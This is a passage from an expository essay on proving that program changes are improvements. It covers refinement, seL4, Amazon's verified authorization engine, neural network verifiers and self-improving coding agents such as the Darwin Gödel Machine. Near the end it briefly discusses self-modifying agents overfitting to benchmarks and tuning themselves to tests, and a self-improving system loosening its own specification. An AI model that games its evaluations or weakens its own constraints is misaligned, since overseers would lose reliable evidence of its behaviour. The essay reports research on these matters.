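The loop never checks whether i and j have passed each other. It doesn't need to, because the specification requires nothing if k doesn't occur. The same laws lead to the old program if the starting condition is "k occurs at p or later". As with Burstall and Darlington's eureka step, the laws give no guidance on which condition to choose.

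They don't show that the new program is faster either. If the key occurs only in the middle of the list, the new search looks at every number and the old one at half of them.

### Changing how data is stored

Data refinement covers changes to how a program represents its data. Suppose a specification uses a set s of numbers from 0 to 31, and the program stores the set as a 32-bit word w. The two are related if bit i of w is 1 exactly when i is in s.

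One operation removes any number from a non-empty set and returns it. The program can pick the lowest 1 bit and clear it with `w & (w − 1)`. If the set is {1, 3}, w is 1010 in binary, w − 1 is 1001, and their bitwise AND is 1000, which represents {3}. The proof shows that if s and w are related before the operation, the new w is related to one of the results the specification allows. This is the square from CompCert's proof, except that the specification may allow several next states and the program only has to match one.

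If the new representation stays inside a module, the module's exported functions can still equal the old ones. Ye and colleagues point out that if the new representation appears in the types callers see, equality no longer makes sense and the proof needs a relation between the old and new types.

Peter Lammich's Isabelle Refinement Framework supports both kinds of step in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) used it to refine a mathematical specification into an efficient LLVM program. Typical steps are computing a solution by repeated approximation and storing a model as a sparse matrix, which omits the zeros. Refinement is transitive, so the final program meets the original specification.

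The speed of programs verified in Isabelle/HOL varies widely. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) reports that Lammich's verified checker for the proofs that SAT solvers output is twice as fast as the standard unverified one. But a verified model checker, which looks for errors in descriptions of systems, was 10 to 50 times slower than the established tool SPIN. In *IsaGraphLib* (2026), a library of graph algorithms, each algorithm's proof relies only on the specification of its data structures, so developers can replace a data structure without proving the algorithm again.

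### An operating system kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a small program that controls the hardware on behalf of the rest of an operating system. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code refines an abstract specification, apart from about 1,200 lines that start the machine. They also left out 600 lines of assembly code.

The kernel's scheduler decides which thread runs next. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing useful. A more detailed specification narrows this to a simple policy based on priority and turn-taking. The C code refines the detailed specification, which refines the abstract one.

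Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including roughly nine spent on tools and libraries. It is 200,000 lines long. While proving the C code, the team found 144 defects in it, in addition to 16 found earlier through use.

Klein and colleagues also recorded how much work later changes caused:

- Local optimizations that didn't alter observable behaviour took little effort to prove again.
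- A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove.
- A new way of replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to prove, because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel.

So in this project too, changes that preserved behaviour were the easy case. For its most important optimization, a fast path for messages between programs, the team went back to proving equality. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* a proof that the fast path does exactly what the ordinary path does. An early version of the fast path took 224 processor cycles per message, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly in a similar kernel.

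### Amazon's authorization engine

An Amazon Web Services engine decides a billion times a second whether to allow a request to access customers' data. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe how Amazon replaced this engine over four years. No formal specification existed, so the team reconstructed one from the old Java code and its documentation. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved 52 properties of it, including that a rule denying a request overrides any rule allowing it.

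They then wrote a faster implementation and proved that it returns the same result as the specification on every input. Matching a name against a pattern such as `photo-*.jpg` can take exponential time in the specification, but takes at most quadratic time in the implementation. A compiler written for the project translates the implementation into Java.

The team relied on tests, not a proof, to show that the new engine behaves the same as the old one. They ran the two side by side on live requests during 2023, starting with 0.1% of requests and working up to all of them. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about twelve days' worth at a billion a second. Amazon switched to the new engine in 2024, and the time per decision fell by 65% on average.

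The proofs, the compiler and testing each took about a third of the effort. This work now lets the team require an optimization to meet the existing specification. For a new feature, they write a new specification, prove that it is backward compatible with the old one, and then prove that the code meets the new one.

### Probabilities and tolerances

Annabelle McIver and Morgan extended the calculus to programs that make random choices. They replace the condition Q with a function f that gives each final state a non-negative score. Then wp(S, f) is the expected score that S guarantees from a given starting state, and S′ refines S if wp(S, f) ≤ wp(S′, f) for every f. If f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is the probability of a correct answer.

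One example is the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. Each round accepts a composite number as prime with a probability of at most ¼ and never rejects a prime. A program that runs 20 rounds is almost never wrong. If the specification allows one error in a thousand, five rounds are enough, because (¼)⁵ is 1/1,024. The five-round program provably refines the specification and does at most a quarter of the work, although it makes more errors.

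In 2012 Michael Carbin and colleagues published a method for proving what they called acceptability properties of programs that deliberately give approximate answers. Some of these properties relate each run of the approximate program to a run of the original. In one of their examples, a search engine shows fewer results when it is busy. If the original would show fewer than ten results, the approximate version must show the same number. Otherwise it must show at least ten.

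Numerical programs need a similar relation to allow for changes in rounding. *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs* (2025) requires the old and new programs to have the same visible effects and to return values related by a chosen relation R. If R is equality, this is ordinary equivalence, but R could also be "within 1% of each other".

Unlike refinement, such a tolerance isn't transitive, which is a weakness for a system that changes itself repeatedly. If ten successive changes may each raise a result by 1%, the last version's result can be 10.5% above the first's, even though every proof was correct. The system therefore has to compare each new version with a fixed reference instead of its predecessor.

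### What a loose specification lets through

Havoc, a statement that may set the output to anything, is probably the weakest useful example of a specification. *Towards Compositional Feedback in Non-Deterministic and Non-Input-Receptive Systems* (2015) calls it the most nondeterministic statement. Every program that finishes and changes only the output refines it.

Real specifications can have the same fault on a smaller scale. As written, seL4's abstract scheduler is allowed to pick the idle thread every time. A kernel that did so would never run an application, but its scheduler would still refine that part of the specification.

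Refinement can also destroy security. Klein and colleagues give the example of a specification that sets a public variable to either 0 or 1. A program may refine it by choosing 0 if a secret variable is non-zero and 1 otherwise. The specification allows both values, but the program's choice between them reveals whether the secret is zero. The rule that secrets must not affect public outputs concerns pairs of runs, and *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) notes that the usual formulations of this rule can't serve directly as the specification in a chain of refinements. To prove that seL4 keeps secrets, the team had to remove the choices that other programs could observe, and they replaced part of the scheduler with a fixed rotation. They also kept the looser specification so they could try other schedulers later.

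Amazon's team deliberately dropped milliseconds from dates and times to simplify the specification and the proofs, reasoning that a change to a customer's rules can take seconds to spread anyway. On live requests, this sometimes led to a different decision from the old engine's. The team found and corrected seven mismatches on live requests, including this one. The proofs were valid, and all seven mismatches came from the specification.

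Comparing the new engine with the old one exposed these omissions because the two were supposed to behave the same. If a change is meant to alter behaviour, some differences are intended and others are mistakes, and somebody has to decide which are which.

A self-improving system would also need a rule about who may edit the specification. It could safely replace a specification with a refinement of it, since any program that meets the new one also meets the old one. If it loosened the specification, a proof would no longer guarantee everything the old one required. But a system that only tightens its specification gradually loses the freedom to change its behaviour that made refinement useful, and may end up with a specification that only equivalent programs meet.

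### When the specification ranks outcomes

Both searches refine the specification, so a system that accepts any refinement could switch back and forth between them forever. To prove that a switch is an improvement, the system needs a theorem about which outcome is better.

Such theorems exist for some changes in behaviour. One example is a change to a program that plans a round trip through a set of cities. The new version runs the old one, tries replacing two legs of the trip with two others, and keeps the result only if it still visits every city and is shorter. For four cities at the corners of a square with 1 km sides, it might replace a 4.83 km route that crosses itself with a 4 km route. The proof that the new route is never longer takes a few lines, because the program compares the two lengths before it chooses. The proof covers every map and doesn't require finding the best route.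 The new version is slower, though, because the extra step takes time.

In McIver and Morgan's terms, this compares the two programs by a single score f. The Gödel machine's target theorem has much the same form, with expected reward as the score. Refinement requires the inequality for every possible f, so it doesn't depend on what anyone values. But this also means that a program that always finishes and makes no random choices can only be replaced by an equivalent one. Using a single score lets the system replace such a program with a better one, but the score may be badly chosen. For example, if a driver has to reach one of the cities by noon, a score that counts only kilometres can rank a route that arrives late above one that arrives on time.

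## Why is it so hard to prove that a change in learned competence is an improvement?

The proof about the route planner was short because the program can measure both routes before it chooses one. An image classifier can't measure how right it is. Suppose an old classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and a retrained one labels 920 correctly, but the new one fails on 30 images that the old one got right. It must then have corrected 50 of the old one's mistakes:

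| | New classifier right | New classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier right | 870 | 30 |
| Old classifier wrong | 50 | 50 |

Each classifier is right on some inputs that the other gets wrong, so somebody has to decide how to weigh the 50 gains against the 30 losses. If all mistakes count the same, the new classifier is better, with 20 fewer mistakes. But the 30 new mistakes might be pedestrians that a car no longer detects, and the 50 corrections might be parking signs. The new classifier is worse if each new mistake is more than 5/3 as bad as each one it corrects. Even if all mistakes count the same, it becomes worse if the images it newly gets wrong become more than 5/3 times as common as before, relative to those it newly gets right. A programming language's semantics defines what each classifier outputs, but not how often each image will turn up or how bad each error is.

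Some claims about the two classifiers are easy to prove. Running both on the 1,000 images proves that the new one is more accurate on those images. If the images were drawn at random from a fixed source, we can also calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy on that source, which is about 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. That guarantee depends on how the images were sampled, so it doesn't cover next year's images if they come from a different source.

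### Speedups and competence compared

| | Speedup | Change in learned competence |
|---|---|---|
| What defines the right answer? | The old program, on every input | Labels on some examples |
| What does the theorem claim? | The same answer on each input | A higher score on average |
| Does the proof need a model of the environment? | Not for equivalence | Yes, to say which inputs will come and what errors cost |
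| Can people prove it part by part? | Yes | Usually not |
| What does a failed proof cost? | Speed, while the answers stay as they were | The system keeps making errors that it could have corrected |

Equivalence proofs combine because a part that returns the same answers as before can't disturb the rest of the program. Improvements in average accuracy don't combine this way, since every part can improve while the whole gets worse. Suppose three classifiers vote, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 97.2% of the time. If they are replaced with three classifiers that are each right 92% of the time but always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 92% of the time.

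A failed proof also matters more for a learning system than for an optimizer, which can try another rewrite. A system that can't prove its retrained classifier is better has no obvious alternative to try, because every candidate is a large array of numbers produced by training. If it accepts only proved improvements and nearly every proof fails, it stops learning. The Gödel machine's utility axioms would specify the missing distribution and how bad each error is, but someone would have to write those axioms correctly.

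### What verifiers prove about a single network

Researchers do prove theorems about trained networks, mostly about robustness. For example, a network is robust at an image it labels correctly if the label stays the same however the pixels change in brightness, as long as none changes by more than 1/255, one step on the usual scale. This property is easy to specify because everyone agrees that a picture of a cat still shows a cat after such small changes.

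The leading verifiers calculate limits on each neuron's output and carry them forward through the network. Many networks use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a tiny network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each term is at most 1, so a verifier that keeps only a range for each term concludes that y ≤ 2. A better verifier bounds each term by a straight line:

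- ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2
- ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

The lines add up to 1, which is the true maximum. When straight lines are too loose, the verifier picks a neuron and treats positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases. Each split can double the work. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how well current tools can prove properties of neural networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases, found a counterexample in 1,182, and gave one incorrect result. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because some problems on the largest network allow only one pixel to change. One set of problems uses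 two vision transformers, which belong to the same family of designs as language models. These have at most 76,000 parameters, because their designers cut the number of layers and attention heads to make verification easier. They label only about 60% of unchanged images correctly.

The competition also included networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. Before choosing the problems, the proposer gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. For two versions of one network, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the results were:

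| Network | Right on unchanged images | Proved right for all allowed changes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wide network is more accurate on ordinary images, and it might also be more robust. If the property were true in every case where the verifier timed out, counting those cases would raise the network's proved share to 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the other network. A system that replaced a network only when the proved score rose would still reject the wide network, because the verifier timed out on it more often.

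Robustness is also only a small part of competence. A classifier that outputs "cat" for every image is perfectly robust, because changing the image never changes its output. And each of these theorems covers only the neighbourhood of one labelled image, while most images the network will process have no label.

Engineers can state properties that cover the whole input space mainly in control problems, where they can write down what must never happen. In one set of problems in the competition, the task is to determine whether a network that certifies a controller's safety is right in every state within given bounds. Those networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. For language models, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why a claim about all texts up to some length is usually impractical to prove. A verifier that only runs the model may have to try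 every text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Proof is practical only if somebody can describe the allowed inputs with a compact rule that the verifier can exploit.

### Comparing an old network with a new one

Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs never differ by more than ε on a given set of inputs. They are top-1 equivalent if they always give the highest score to the same class. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving ε-equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) shows the same for top-1 equivalence. A counterexample is therefore easy to check once found, but every known method of proving that none exists can take exponential time.

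The proof for ε-equivalence reduces verifying one network to comparing two. To check whether a network N can break a rule, one builds a second network from N and an encoding of the rule, so that the two networks differ exactly when some input makes N break the rule. A fast algorithm for comparing networks would therefore also give a fast way to verify a single network.

People mostly compare networks after compressing them. Quantization stores the parameters with fewer digits, and pruning removes some of them. Both speed up learned programs, and a proof about either the original or the compressed network can sometimes help with the other. Suppose every score differs by at most τ between the original and the pruned network. The gap between two scores can then differ by at most 2τ. If τ is 0.5 and the pruned network scores "cat" at least 1.5 above "dog" throughout some neighbourhood of inputs,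 the original scores "cat" at least 0.5 above "dog" there. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this margin to extend robustness results from a pruned network to the original.

Reusing the proof itself is less dependable. *MUC-G4* (2025) finds that the core of a robustness proof often still holds after quantization, because most neurons stay on or off as before. It also finds that pruning disturbs this pattern, so the new search requires more computation. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) provides Lean-checked error bounds for compressed transformers, but each bound covers the error from a single matrix multiplication, not the whole model.

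These methods can show that a compressed network has lost little, but they can't show that a retrained network has improved. The two classifiers at the start of this section disagree on at least 80 of 1,000 images, so a verifier would correctly report that they aren't equivalent.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a theorem of the kind a competence gate would need. For a model M, a distribution D of inputs with their correct answers, and a score f, it has the form

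E[f(correct answer, M(input))] ≥ b

so the model's average score over the whole distribution is at least b. In their experiments f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes b a guaranteed accuracy.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers then worked out how the models find the largest number. A model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and it copies the number with the most attention to its output. Given (12, 40, 7, 33), it gives the 40 about 5,700 times as much attention as the 33, so it outputs 40.

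There are 64⁴ possible inputs, nearly 17 million, and running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. Knowing how the model works allows a shorter proof. One version checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and deduces what it can about the rest. Shorter ones rely on more of the explanation and treat everything it leaves out as an error of the worst possible kind:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
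|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

With cruder handling of the errors, one proof of about the last length guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

Gross and colleagues prove that their calculation never gives a figure above a model's true accuracy, whatever the model's parameters, and then run it on a particular model. A wrong explanation of the model therefore makes the guarantee weak, but not false.

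The guarantees shrink because a model's parts contain small irregularities that nobody can explain, and a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which the resulting errors all add up. If a hundred parts each contribute an error of up to 0.01, the worst-case total is 1, although independent random errors of that size would typically total about 0.1 or less. Gross and colleagues regard this as a key obstacle to short proofs, and it gets worse as models gain more parts.

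Proving that one model is better than another requires a bound on each, as with running times. If the old model were 96% accurate, the 95.31% guarantee wouldn't be enough to prove that a model with 99.92% accuracy is better.

Even a good specification wouldn't be enough. Finding the largest of four numbers has a perfect specification, and one line of ordinary code solves the problem. Gross and colleagues also state the input distribution exactly (every sequence is equally likely). Yet their short proofs guaranteed much less accuracy than the models actually have. Proofs about learned skill are hard partly because nobody can define the right answers, and partly because the parameters, unlike CompCert's source code, contain no convenient structure for a proof to follow.

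### Could interpretability make the proofs easier?

Better explanations of networks should help with the second difficulty, and researchers have taken compact proofs somewhat further. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later work obtained useful bounds for transformers trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks) and related algebraic operations, which are again tasks with exact rules. The main bottleneck is that people write each proof by hand. The paper proposes deriving proofs from crosscoders, separate networks trained to describe a model's activity across several layers as a combination of simpler features.

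Such descriptions are approximate, and a proof has to account for the error. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to bound the difference between parts of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the interpretable networks that researchers substitute for them. The bounds covered all inputs in a region around a sentence, large enough to include versions with synonyms. In later layers the difference grew so large that the interpretations arguably stopped being meaningful. Direct attacks found large differences too, so the problem was not just a weakness of the verifier. Retraining one of the substitutes with verification in mind cut the proved bound by about 90%, but even then only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to stay among the top 20.

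The verifier couldn't handle GPT-2 as a whole, so Ladner and Althoff built the region of inputs separately for each layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses GPT-2, and certifies statements about attention in its first two layers for small neighbourhoods of five sample inputs. This version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. None of this work proves that any language model performs its tasks well.

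Better specifications would help with the first difficulty, and partial ones already exist. One of the competition's problem sets contains networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, along with rules that the prediction must stay within a certain range when the sensor readings stay within theirs. A developer could require every retrained version to obey such rules. This would exclude some bad versions, but it wouldn't rank the ones that pass.

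I expect interpretability to extend proofs first to skills that people could have programmed themselves, because those skills have a specification that a network can be proved to meet. An explanation of how a network recognizes sparrows might show that it uses beaks and wing bars, but it wouldn't define which photographs show a sparrow or establish how many sparrows the next thousand photographs will contain.

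### Agents that test their changes instead

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the proofs. They argue that proving a change to an AI system is beneficial is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. Their example is a coding agent that gets a new testing tool. Even a tool that seems sure to help may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different setup, depending on how the agent's language model was trained.

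The change in this example is ordinary code, and one could prove a good deal about it. But whether the change helps depends on how a trained network responds to it, and nobody has a theorem about that. So improvement is hard to prove not only for changes to the learned parameters, but also for changes to any program built around them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, built on a language model whose parameters never change. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, and that agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own Python code. The new agent then attempts 10 tasks from a benchmark, and more if it does well on those. Every agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, but agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked in later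 rounds.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The system's changes included finer editing tools and a procedure for trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt. The gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the first agent solved 19.0% and the best one 59.5%.

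Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended this lineage. Schmidhuber's target theorem compares long-run rewards, so it would in principle allow a temporary drop in score, but someone would have to prove in advance that the drop would lead to a higher long-run reward.

Choosing candidates by their test scores also brings back the problem of picking the luckiest one. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full set, while the first agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%). Zhang and colleagues add that language models have probably seen SWE-bench in training, and that a benchmark may leave out properties people care about, such as safety.

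They also assume that an agent that is better at coding tasks is better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between the scores that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine and the success of an agent's best descendant was only 0.285.

Wang and colleagues' system scores an agent by the success rate of its family, meaning the total successes of the agent and all its descendants divided by their total attempts. Suppose each agent attempts 20 tasks. Agent A solves 12 and its two children solve 8 each, while agent B solves 10 and its children solve 14 and 15. A solves more tasks than B, but its family's rate is 28/60, or 47%, and B's is 39/60, or 65%. The system will therefore tend to pick B for the next modification. This estimate had a correlation of 0.778 with later success, after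 Wang and colleagues removed the results that would have revealed the answer.

Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it knew exactly how good each candidate's best descendant would be on average. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that proofs use no resources. These assumptions remove much of what makes Schmidhuber's problem hard, and their actual system has only estimates of that average.

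Starting from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in processor time, using 517 hours instead of 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the same agent improved from 34.8% to 40.1%, which shows that much of the gain was real.

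Other groups have continued in this direction. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system edit the procedure that generates its modifications, a procedure that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², which accepts a modification to itself only after an evaluation that is hidden from it. Hiding the evaluation makes it harder for an agent to tune itself to the test, but the score is still an average over tasks that somebody chose.

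### When every answer can be checked

One large exception is systems whose answers can be checked, such as SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for true-or-false values that make it true. If it finds some, anyone can check them by putting them into the formula. If it reports that none exist, it can output a proof, which a small checker verifies step by step. Users who accept only checked answers won't accept a wrong one, however the solver searches.

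A system can therefore replace such a searcher with a learned one, even if nobody has proved anything about the new one. The new searcher may take longer or miss answers that the old one found, but it can't introduce a wrong answer. The same applies to the agents that write Lean proofs for Ye and colleagues. If the agents used a different language model, Lean would still check their proofs in the same way.

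To avoid missing answers that the old searcher would have found, the system can alternate between the old and new searchers, giving each half the computing time and its own memory, and stop when either finds an answer that passes the check. If the old searcher would have found an answer within an hour, the system will now find one within two hours, plus the time spent switching. This is easy to prove without knowing anything about the new searcher. If the new searcher is a thousand times as fast as the old one on some problems, the system will still be about 500 times as fast on them.

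The neural network competition could directly check only one of its two kinds of answer. A tool that claimed to have found a counterexample had to submit the input, and the organizers ran the network on it. A tool that claimed a property holds submitted no proof, so unless the answer was known in advance, the organizers could discover a mistake only if another tool found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for these answers as a longer-term goal. Vibecheck, the verifier that took second place, was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote much of its code. It solved 3,108 problems and doesn't appear in the list of tools with incorrect results, but 1,947 of its answers were claims that a property holds, which nobody could check directly.

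Checking also has limits. Proofs that no solution exists can be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule and colleagues used a SAT solver to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes. A check may also cover only part of what people want. A program can quickly confirm that a route visits every city and measure its length, but it can't quickly confirm that no shorter route exists.

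We have nothing to check the labels of the bird photographs against. If someone wrote a program that accepted a label only when it was correct, we could classify every photograph perfectly by trying each possible label and keeping the one the program accepted, so we would not need to train a classifier.
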